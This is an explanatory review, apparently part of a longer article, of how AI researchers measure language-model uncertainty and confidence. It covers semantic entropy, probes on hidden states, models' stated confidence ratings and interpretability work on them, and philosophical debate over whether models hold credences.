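A concept probability describes how often a model gives one particular answer. To measure how spread out the model's answers to a question are, researchers compute the entropy of their distribution. Many supporters of the second view equate a model's uncertainty with this entropy, provided the distribution is over meanings rather than exact wordings.

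### Bits of uncertainty

Entropy is the average surprise of a random draw. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which comes to 0 for a certain outcome, 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 2 for a probability of 1/4. The average over all outcomes is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If k outcomes are equally likely, H is log₂ k, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which makes every figure about 30% smaller.

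*String entropy* treats every exact wording as a separate outcome. *Semantic entropy* first merges the wordings that have the same meaning. In the Australia example:

| Outcomes | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six wordings | 0.28, 0.17, 0.15, 0.32, 0.05, 0.03 | 2.25 bits |
| Two cities | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.97 bits |

The model is close to evenly split between the cities. The remaining 1.28 bits are uncertainty about wording alone, as the chain rule for entropy makes explicit:

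H(string) = H(meaning) + H(string | meaning)

The last term is the entropy of the wordings within each city, averaged over the cities. Among answers that name Canberra, the three wordings have probabilities of 0.47, 0.28 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 1.53 bits. The entropy for Sydney is lower, at 0.91 bits, because one wording dominates. Weighting the two entropies by the cities' probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40, gives an average of 1.28 bits.

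The new version of the model sometimes adds "ACT" after "Canberra", which raises its string entropy from 2.25 to 2.50 bits but leaves its semantic entropy at 0.97 bits.

Semantic entropy is calculated for a question rather than for a single answer, so it is 0.97 bits whether the model happens to write "Canberra" or "Sydney". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, the spread of what a model might output, from confidence, its belief that a given answer is correct. The probability of the leading answer doesn't determine the entropy either. If Canberra kept its 0.60 but four other cities shared the rest equally, the entropy would rise to 1.77 bits. Entropy is also not a probability, so researchers can't check whether answers with a value of 0.97 are right 97% of the time. They mostly use AUROC to test how well it ranks questions.

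### From samples to an entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the term "semantic entropy" and a way to estimate it. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy of the totals.

The grouping relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it entails nothing. The program therefore puts the question in front of every answer before comparing them.

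The judge is DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If the judge finds entailment in both directions, the answer joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 300 generated answers by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% on CoQA (questions about a supplied passage). This procedure is an automatic collapsing function, in the previous section's terms, but it covers only strings that the model generated.

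Suppose we draw ten answers from the Australia model. Six are Canberra, in all three wordings, and four are Sydney, in only two of the three wordings, because "The capital is Sydney" never comes up. The probabilities of the wordings that were drawn add up to 0.60 for Canberra and 0.37 for Sydney. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.62 and 0.38, and the entropy is 0.96 bits.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues added a variant called discrete semantic entropy for models whose token probabilities are hidden. It uses only the share of samples in each group, here 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.97 bits. They found that it performed about as well as the original.

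The count-only variant is arguably more faithful than the standard 2024 version because it avoids length normalisation. Length normalisation means adding up average probabilities per token instead of string probabilities, so the totals are no longer concept probabilities, even before rescaling.

Both variants depend on how the researchers sample. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but excluded unlikely tokens at each step, which removes some rare answers. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples are less varied but more accurate. So the setting that best predicts errors may not be the one that best measures the spread of the model's own distribution.

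Small samples also make the entropy look too low. The true value for the Australia question is 0.97 bits, but the count-only estimate averages 0.89 with ten samples and 0.80 with five. Five samples have a 9% chance of all naming the same city, which makes the estimate zero. With ten samples, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however many answers the model might give. Liang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by McCabe and colleagues that both variants underestimate the true entropy, and that estimating the total number of meanings can correct the bias. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) takes a similar approach and uses the number of meanings found in 100 samples as its reference.

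### How well it finds errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions from each dataset and ten answers per question. For the largest model, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It did better than string entropy, with or without length normalisation, and better than P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when judging its own answer.

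Counting the different meanings also predicted fairly well whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The count alone reached an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA, where most questions produced just one or two meanings.

The comparison with P(True) was less than fair, because it used OPT models smaller than the model Kadavath and colleagues had used, and ten solved examples in the prompt instead of twenty. OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind both papers, later reported in a blog post also called *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that software bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been, so the 2024 figures are a better guide.

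In the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues focused more narrowly on "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change when only the random draw changes. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

They tested six assistant models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia passages (with the passages removed), life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences, GPT-3.5 took over from DeBERTa as the judge of entailment, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset were:

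| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| String entropy, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

The gap between semantic and string entropy is strong evidence that merging wordings helps, because the two scores use the same samples and differ mainly in the merging. Liang and colleagues measured the other term in the chain rule, the entropy of the wording given the meaning (1.28 bits in the Australia example). It correlated only weakly with whether the answer was correct, so ignoring it seems to lose little.

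*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes the further step of interpreting inconsistent answers as a sign of "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". That interpretation is natural for factual questions with one right answer, but other tasks can call for a wide spread of answers, such as imitating a die roll or naming any city in Australia.

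Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate uncertainty due to missing information from variety inherent in the data. A later method by Hou and colleagues, included in a survey by Liang and colleagues, generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the model's answers across them. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the spread probably comes from ambiguity in the question.

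### Semantic entropy probes

Sampling and comparing answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating a single answer, according to OATML. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that needs less compute, and in the process tested whether the spread over meanings could be detected in the network's internal activations.

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. To train their probes, Kossen and colleagues had a model answer each question once by greedy decoding and stored a hidden state from that run. They then sampled ten more answers, computed the count-only semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the stored hidden state, without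 an answer key.

The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did nearly as well using the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Scores on BioASQ, the life-science dataset, may overstate how well the probes detect semantic entropy, because it contains many yes-no questions, which leave little room for different meanings. A probe could score well there just by recognising the type of question.

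An experiment by Kossen and colleagues makes this explanation unlikely as a general account. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data had contained no such passages. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the probe can't have been responding only to their type.

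Kossen and colleagues also compared their entropy probes with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. Both predicted errors about equally well on familiar datasets. On datasets not used in training, the entropy probes scored an average of 2 to 10 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from a hidden state because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. However, the entropy probes didn't perform as well as full sampling.

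These results support the second view. If a hidden state already indicates how widely the answers will vary before the model writes one, then the variation is not due only to random sampling. A probe can show that this information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer or to state its confidence.

### Which answers count as the same

Like a concept probability, a semantic entropy depends on which answers count as the same for the question. Suppose a model, asked where the Louvre is, writes "Paris" half the time and "France" the other half. Being in Paris entails being in France, but not the other way round, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts the answers in separate groups. The semantic entropy is 1 bit, even though the two answers are compatible. This grouping suits a tourist looking for the museum, but someone who only needs the country could treat the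 answers as the same.

Programs that group answers by meaning sometimes separate answers that belong together, which makes the entropy too high. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the program used by Farquhar and colleagues separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Programs can also merge answers that should stay separate, which makes the entropy too low. In an example from OATML, the question asked which part of the body encephalitis inflames, and the program merged "brain" with "central nervous system", which is too broad to be correct.

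For very short answers, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This would merge "Paris" and "France", but it can't group answers consistently. "France" would match both "Paris" and "Lyon", which contradict each other, so the groups can depend on which answer the program compares first.

Many later methods don't sort answers into sharply separated groups. Liang and colleagues describe some that link answers in a network, with stronger links between answers the judge rates as closer in meaning, and others that place answers in a geometric space and measure the distances between them. These methods can represent "France" as closer to "Paris" than "Berlin" is. They still need a judge of similarity, and changing the judge can change the result for the same samples. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a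 benchmark for detecting false output, kept two-way entailment but used a different judge from some earlier implementations, so its semantic entropies aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

### Many claims in one answer

Two-way entailment is a poor way to group long answers. If two biographies agree on nineteen facts and differ on the twentieth, neither entails the other. Each may then be put in its own group, which makes the semantic entropy as high as if they had nothing in common.

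Farquhar and colleagues measured the entropy of single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They computed the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions to score the claim. This score predicted false claims better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

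The procedure needs eighteen new answers per claim. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim. If GPT-4 gives an answer such as "unknown" every time, all its answers have the same meaning and the semantic entropy is zero, which would normally indicate certainty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers were of this kind.

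*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler method for single claims. It takes 25 new responses to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither, and uses the entropy over these three groups as the score. But the entropy would be zero if all 25 responses contradicted the claim, just as it would be if they all supported it. And if half of the responses included a true detail and half left it out, the entropy would be 1 bit, even though the model might have omitted the detail only for brevity. For single claims, how often the model agrees with the claim may be a better measure than entropy.

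### Errors that never vary

If the Australia model answered Sydney every time, in any wording, its semantic entropy would be zero even though every answer would be wrong. Better grouping can't fix this, because all the answers mean the same thing.

Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, said in a University of Oxford news release (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that AI fails most dangerously when it is "confident and systematic". OATML lists three sources of such failures: false facts or bad reasoning learned in training, training that doesn't carry over to a new setting, and deliberate deception.

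*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. A model that meets this definition can still sometimes give other answers. If a wrong answer has a concept probability of 0.9, all 15 samples will match it about one time in five.

How serious this objection is depends on what the measure is for. If it is meant to show how certain the model is, zero entropy may be accurate for a model that is settled on Sydney, just as a good measure of a person's certainty would be high when that person is certain of something false. But this is little help to a user deciding whether to trust the answer, because entropy would also be zero if the model were settled on the correct one.

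Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless argue that arbitrary errors make up much of the problem, because semantic entropy, which detects only arbitrary errors, did better than a classifier they trained that could in principle learn to detect any kind. This inference is weak because the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset, so it may have done worse for lack of data rather than because consistent errors were rare. The models also date from 2023, and the mix of errors in newer models may well be different.

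Another reply is that the network may contain signs of uncertainty even when its answers agree. Liang and colleagues distinguish four places to look for uncertainty: the contributions of the network's separate components, the hidden states those contributions add up to, the token probabilities and the distribution over meanings. Each is computed from the one before, so each step can lose information but not add any. In their example, a small model's samples agree on a wrong answer to a maths question, but its hidden state resembles those associated with uncertainty.

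To find out how much is lost, they trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, starting with the distribution over meanings (from 20 samples and the greedy answer) and adding one source of information at a time. The results for the assistant model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and on PopQA, another set of factual questions, were:

| Information available to the probe | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, PopQA |
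|---|---|---|
| Distribution over meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Plus separate components | 0.910 | 0.960 |

The distribution over meanings contains most of the information that such probes can extract. For the other two models, a base version of Qwen and an assistant version of Llama, everything else combined added no more than 0.02.

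The hidden states helped most with confident errors, which semantic entropy is most likely to miss. But Liang and colleagues identified these errors by token probability, not by whether repeated samples agreed, so the finding is only indirect evidence about errors that a model repeats in every sample. They also trained their probes on answers marked right or wrong, so the probes may have learned to recognise the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong, whether or not the model is uncertain about its answer.

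## The view that stated confidence is a separate self-assessment

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero, and its token probabilities may be just as misleading. It could still give that answer a low rating if it evaluates its answers after writing them. On the third view, a model does roughly this when a user asks "How sure are you?", so its reply is more than a readout of the probabilities with which it wrote the answer. Wagner and Abend's case for written probabilities doesn't depend on how models arrive at them. Finding out whether models assess themselves at all requires looking inside the network.

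### Training models to report, then just asking

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) describes an early test of this view. The researchers point out that a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, not in the word "vaccine". They wanted GPT-3 to report the same kind of confidence about its arithmetic. They trained it on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label, which was the percentage of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right.

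They then tested the trained model on new kinds of questions. The Brier scores (lower is better) were:

| Score | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Lin and colleagues concluded, partly from the first column, that GPT-3 was using more than its token probabilities. But that column puts token probability at a disadvantage. "Name any prime number smaller than 100" has 25 right answers, so a model that always answers correctly could still give each one a low probability. On multiplication and division, token probability did better than stated confidence, which did no better than a constant.

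The labels also allowed GPT-3 to learn how hard each type of question was without evaluating any particular answer. The researchers tested this with a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model predicted GPT-3's errors less well than stated confidence did, but the difference was tiny on the questions with several right answers (0.297 against 0.290).

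A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked assistant models for a probability without the training. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, an estimate of concept probability. Ten samples tend to overstate the leading answer's share, but doubling the number made little difference. On science questions, asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut the error of ChatGPT's stated confidence from 0.234 to 0.065. On the same questions, however, the stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude 1 was worse calibrated than its sample shares, with an error of 0.265 against 0.216.

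None of this shows that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation. If a model's token probabilities are all too high, a report that subtracts 0.1 from each of them will be better calibrated without containing any new information.

### One signal or two

Neuroscientists have the same problem in explaining human confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) contrasts *first-order* and *second-order* models. In first-order models, a single internal signal produces both the decision and the confidence in it. In second-order models, confidence draws on a partly distinct signal.

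Suppose someone judges whether a shape is moving left or right. In the first-order model, the brain receives one noisy signal, centred on +1 if the motion is rightward and on −1 if it is leftward. The person answers "right" whenever the signal is positive, and their confidence in that answer is the probability of rightward motion given the same signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally common, a signal of +0.5 produces the answer "right" with a confidence of 0.73. Confidence can't drop below 0.5, because any signal that favoured "left" would have made the person answer "left".

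If the person also receives a second signal with its own noise, their confidence can depend on that signal and on the answer they gave. For example, if the first signal is +0.5 and the second is −1.5, the person answers "right" but then notices that this was probably a mistake, and rates the answer at only 0.21 (assuming the two sources of noise are independent).

In a language model, the first-order signal would be the token probabilities of the answer. These can show doubt, because the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same probabilities can't also rank a different token higher.

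### Computed on request, or stored in advance

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for a second signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight assistant model. All six researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. The model first answered trivia questions, usually in a few words. A new prompt then showed it each question and its answer, followed by a request to put the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model filled in a class without writing any reasoning first.

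The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the network has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating.

The *just-in-time* hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when it reaches the request. The *cached retrieval* hypothesis is that the model has already computed its confidence by the line break and stores it there for later use. The two hypotheses predict different results when someone changes the hidden state at the line break.

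**Steering.** The researchers took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first group's to get a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding this direction at the line break on other questions raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

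The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. At the final colon, it was strongest later, in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token.

**Patching.** Next, the researchers replaced the input for every answer token with an average over other answers, which removed the information identifying the answer. High ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original hidden state at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, so a rating that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.27. Restoring the next token recovered nothing.

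In the reverse experiment, they left the answer alone and overwrote the hidden state at the line break with an average. This disrupted the ratings, though again only in part.

To test whether the line break holds a level of confidence or only a summary of the answer, the researchers copied its hidden state from one question to another. When the copied state came from an answer Gemma had rated low, the rating of a highly rated answer fell, although its own question and answer stayed in the prompt. States from highly rated answers raised low ratings. To control for the disturbance that any foreign hidden state might cause, the researchers also swapped states between answers with similar ratings, and these swaps had less effect. This is the best evidence that the line break carries something like a level of confidence, since content from an unrelated trivia question would not be expected to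 push the rating in a particular direction.

In networks of this kind, *attention* adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to each token's hidden state. Attention blocking sets a weight to zero, which cuts the connection between two tokens. If the model worked out its confidence from scratch at the final colon, it would need the connections from that token to the question and the answer. Cutting them changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting the colon's connection to an irrelevant token.

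Cutting the colon's connection to the line break changed up to 21% with a very short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, but made no difference with the full prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that, with the full prompt, the information could also get there through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

The tokens in between include the request itself, which also weakens the case against the just-in-time hypothesis. With the full prompt, cutting every later token off from the answer changed 70% of ratings. Restoring the connection for the line break alone reduced this to 40%. So the line break relays information about the answer, but since 40% of ratings still changed, some of the assessment may happen after the request, in tokens that draw on the answer directly. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route, but not the only one.

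### How much of the rating comes from token probabilities

The researchers tried to predict Gemma's ratings from six measures of the answer's token log-probabilities to find out what the stored information consists of. The measures were the average, lowest, highest, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together they explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. With a differently tuned probe, that hidden state explained about 75% by itself, compared with about 20% for the last token before the answer.

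This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply reports the probability of what it wrote. But it doesn't rule out the second view, because none of the six measures is a concept probability. In the Australia example, greedy decoding writes "Sydney", but a rating based on the distribution over meanings would give that answer only 0.40, below the 0.60 for Canberra, and so would look like error detection. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to sample many answers to each question and check whether the hidden state still predicts the rating after controlling for concept probability.

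Ratings of the same answers also differed between prompts. Gemma rated each answer when it first wrote it, with the instructions about confidence at the start of the prompt, and again when the second prompt showed it the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as relatively stable, but they correlated at 0.63, so one set accounts for only about 40% of the variance in the other. Gemma used greedy decoding both times, so the disagreement can't come from random sampling between runs.

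### How far the findings reach

The partial recovery in the patching experiment doesn't necessarily count against this view, because restoring one token in one layer leaves the corrupted answer in place everywhere else, and most behaviours of a network depend on many overlapping processes. But three quarters of the effect is still unaccounted for, and the stored signal may be one of several contributors.

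The main results also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for maths problems and multiple-choice questions, although swaps on the multiple-choice questions worked mainly in one direction. Results were mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the line break worked, but overwriting it had no effect. Probes detected information about the rating throughout the reasoning, increasing towards its end, so the rating may not have depended on the copy at the line break. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which left little variation to study. Three models of at most 27 billion parameters, answering mostly short questions, provide limited evidence about the much larger systems that most people use.

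The probe results also need to be read with caution, because the probes could predict Gemma's ratings from the token right after the line break, even though steering and patching suggest that the network doesn't use the information there. The 38% is therefore convincing mainly because the interventions had already shown that the line break matters. The researchers also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so we don't know whether an instruction to answer hesitantly would change the stored signal or only how the model expresses it.

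### How a separate evaluation can catch an error

A person may fail to recall a name, blurt out the wrong one and realise at once that it's wrong. A follow-up paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), compares the two signals in a language model to recall and recognition. The model has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. Once the answer is complete, the model can process it together with the question and assess how well they fit. P(True), which has a model judge a finished answer, uses the same difference.

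In the follow-up, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. Among the wrong answers, token log-probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would flag as wrong (an AUROC of 0.481), while stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.737). This supports the idea that a second signal underlies both the ratings and the flags.

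This result is weaker evidence that the signal tracks the truth. The rating and the flag are both Gemma's own verdicts on the same answer, and they could agree because they share a bias. Log-probabilities and stated confidence were about equally good at predicting which answers were right (0.76 and 0.74, respectively).

The flags were still informative. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since about three quarters of its answers were right, roughly five in six of the answers it flagged were wrong. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second, and this gain can't have come from chance in sampling because Gemma used greedy decoding.

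Still, Gemma missed more than two thirds of its errors. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, even plausible ones. This may be because it is biased towards its own answers, or just because the wrong answers a model gives are the ones it rates as most plausible.

In the follow-up, restoring the line break's hidden state after corrupting the answer recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but overwriting that state in an intact prompt had no effect. The last token of the answer appears to carry much the same information.

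### Separate doesn't mean accurate

In the second-order model, the second signal may be noisier than the first. Fleming and Daw give the example of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess what is in front of them well above chance but have little idea whether they guessed right. Self-evaluation can also be better than performance, when the second signal contains information that reached the decision too late or not at all.

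Something a little like blindsight may occur in language models. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would get a question right, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked only for a rating. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, so the hidden states contained information about accuracy. But the directions the two probes used were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

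Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and scores along them can still be correlated.

Their steering results are more informative. By adding a confidence direction to the hidden states, they moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on trivia questions from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. The questions stayed the same, and the model rated its chances without answering them. If an adjustment this simple can move the ratings so far, training could presumably also raise them without adding to the model's knowledge.

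Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed when the model solved a problem and rated itself in the same reply. Their cosine similarity fell as low as −0.63, but reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating. This suggests asking for the rating separately, but Tian and colleagues had found that ChatGPT was better calibrated on trivia when it gave a single answer and a rating together (calibration error 0.068) than when it was asked for the rating afterwards (0.131). The set-ups differ because ChatGPT had its answer in front of it both times, while the smaller models in Miao and Ungar's rating-only test hadn't answered the questions.

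If ratings are often too high, part of the cause may be how the network turns an assessment into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to a circuit, a small group of connected components within the network, and reports that intervening on it substantially improves calibration.

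## The view that there may be no single degree of belief to report

The first three views differ on where to look for a model's confidence, but all assume that it exists. On the fourth view, a model may have no settled degree of belief in a claim, only numbers that vary with the method used to get them.

### What a credence is supposed to do

Suppose Ann's credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7. By the axioms of probability, her credence that it won't rain should be 0.3. Her credence should also guide her choices, so that her credence and how much she minds getting wet together explain whether she packs an umbrella. And it should change with evidence. If she hears a forecast of rain, and such forecasts are twice as likely before wet days as before dry ones, her odds should double from 7:3 to 14:3, which raises her credence to about 0.82.

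Keeling and Street distinguish two accounts of what credences are. Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states that help cause behaviour. Behaviourists hold that having certain credences is just making choices consistent enough that we can describe them as pursuing certain goals in light of those credences. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to models have the mentalist account in mind, because these researchers expect credences to explain how a model works and seldom base the attributions on the model's choices.

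### Three claims about models

Keeling and Street first claim that researchers mean it literally when they say a language model has confidence. This can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not just in which word comes next. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty rather than only give calibrated numbers, and they distinguish this honesty from imitating a well-calibrated person.

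The second claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence, since it learns in training to write as people do, and people report their confidence. A better argument is that credences would explain what models can do. For instance, a model can navigate a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has internal degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this.

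Keeling and Street also consider probes that use a model's hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones. They reply that this information need not belong to a belief and could belong to something like a desire, if the model's desires happened to match the truth. That seems far-fetched. Their stronger reply is that even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. Kumaran and colleagues later found that changing a hidden state moves Gemma's ratings up or down, which comes closer to showing a graded state that affects behaviour. It still falls short of showing a credence in the full sense, because the effects they measured were on the ratings themselves.

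The third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

### The case against each measurement

**Stated reports.** A model usually draws its report at random. If it would write "90%" half the time and "75%" the other half, chance decides which figure the user sees, so the user can't simply take that figure as the model's credence. Reports can still be informative on average, despite the noise. Keeling and Street accept that a hundred reports clustered around 95% might plausibly indicate a credence of about 95%, though using many reports this way is already a version of the next method.

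**Consistency of samples.** How often a model repeats an answer depends partly on the user's settings. A low temperature makes answers more uniform. So does top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. With p close to 0, nearly all the answers will agree, however unsure the model may be. Keeling and Street think that researchers can avoid this distortion by using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all tokens. But they find no reason to expect the frequency of an answer to match a credence. A person who is 60% sure of an answer may give it every time, just as someone may call heads on every toss of a coin biased towards heads.

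**Output probabilities.** These belong to tokens, while credences belong to propositions, so we need a rule for getting from one to the other. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the next-token probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for other affirmatives such as "Absolutely", 0.20 for "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for irrelevant words. Keeling and Street reject three rules, which give the following results for these invented figures:

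| Rule | Credence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores other ways of saying yes |
| Sum over all affirmatives | 0.60 | Irrelevant words take up some of the probability |
| Affirmatives ÷ (affirmatives + negatives) | 0.75 | Ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim |

"Probably" is hard to include because it already expresses a degree of confidence, and it isn't obvious how to combine that with the 0.12. Also, none of the three rules specifies which wording of the question to use. "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" means the same as the original question but can produce different probabilities.

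### Defining credence through "yes" and "no"

The last rule in the table has defenders. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, agree that a next-token probability isn't a strength of belief, since it measures how likely a word is to appear in a text. They try to derive one from it by asking "Is it the case that p?", where p is any proposition. They can't fully endorse the probability of "Yes" as the credence, because a model may also agree by writing "indeed", or avoid the question by writing that it can't discuss such matters. They therefore define the credence as

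cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to p, and ds(p) that of all replies that dissent.

Hofweber and colleagues leave hedged replies out of their definition of credence so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. That question would be muddled if the hedges helped to define the credence. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about "Probably", but it doesn't solve the problem of wording. The definition relies on one wording of the question put to the model, and they don't explain why that wording should count. The definition also fails for a model that can lie, as they acknowledge.

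A language model could have credences without being obliged to keep them coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that belief differs from states such as imagination because a belief is defective if it is false. The internal states of a base model are defective only if they predict text badly, and the text it learns from is full of contradictions. The model can therefore give both a claim and its negation more than 0.5 without doing anything wrong. They call such a model "arational", meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

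Hofweber and colleagues think coherence norms do apply to models that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness, for example by having people reward true answers. They think the norms may also apply to models that receive information through a camera or learn from texts selected for being true. One complication they mention is that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Another is that most chatbots have been trained both to reproduce text and to be truthful, so an incoherent chatbot may be failing to be rational or may be accurately reproducing incoherent text.

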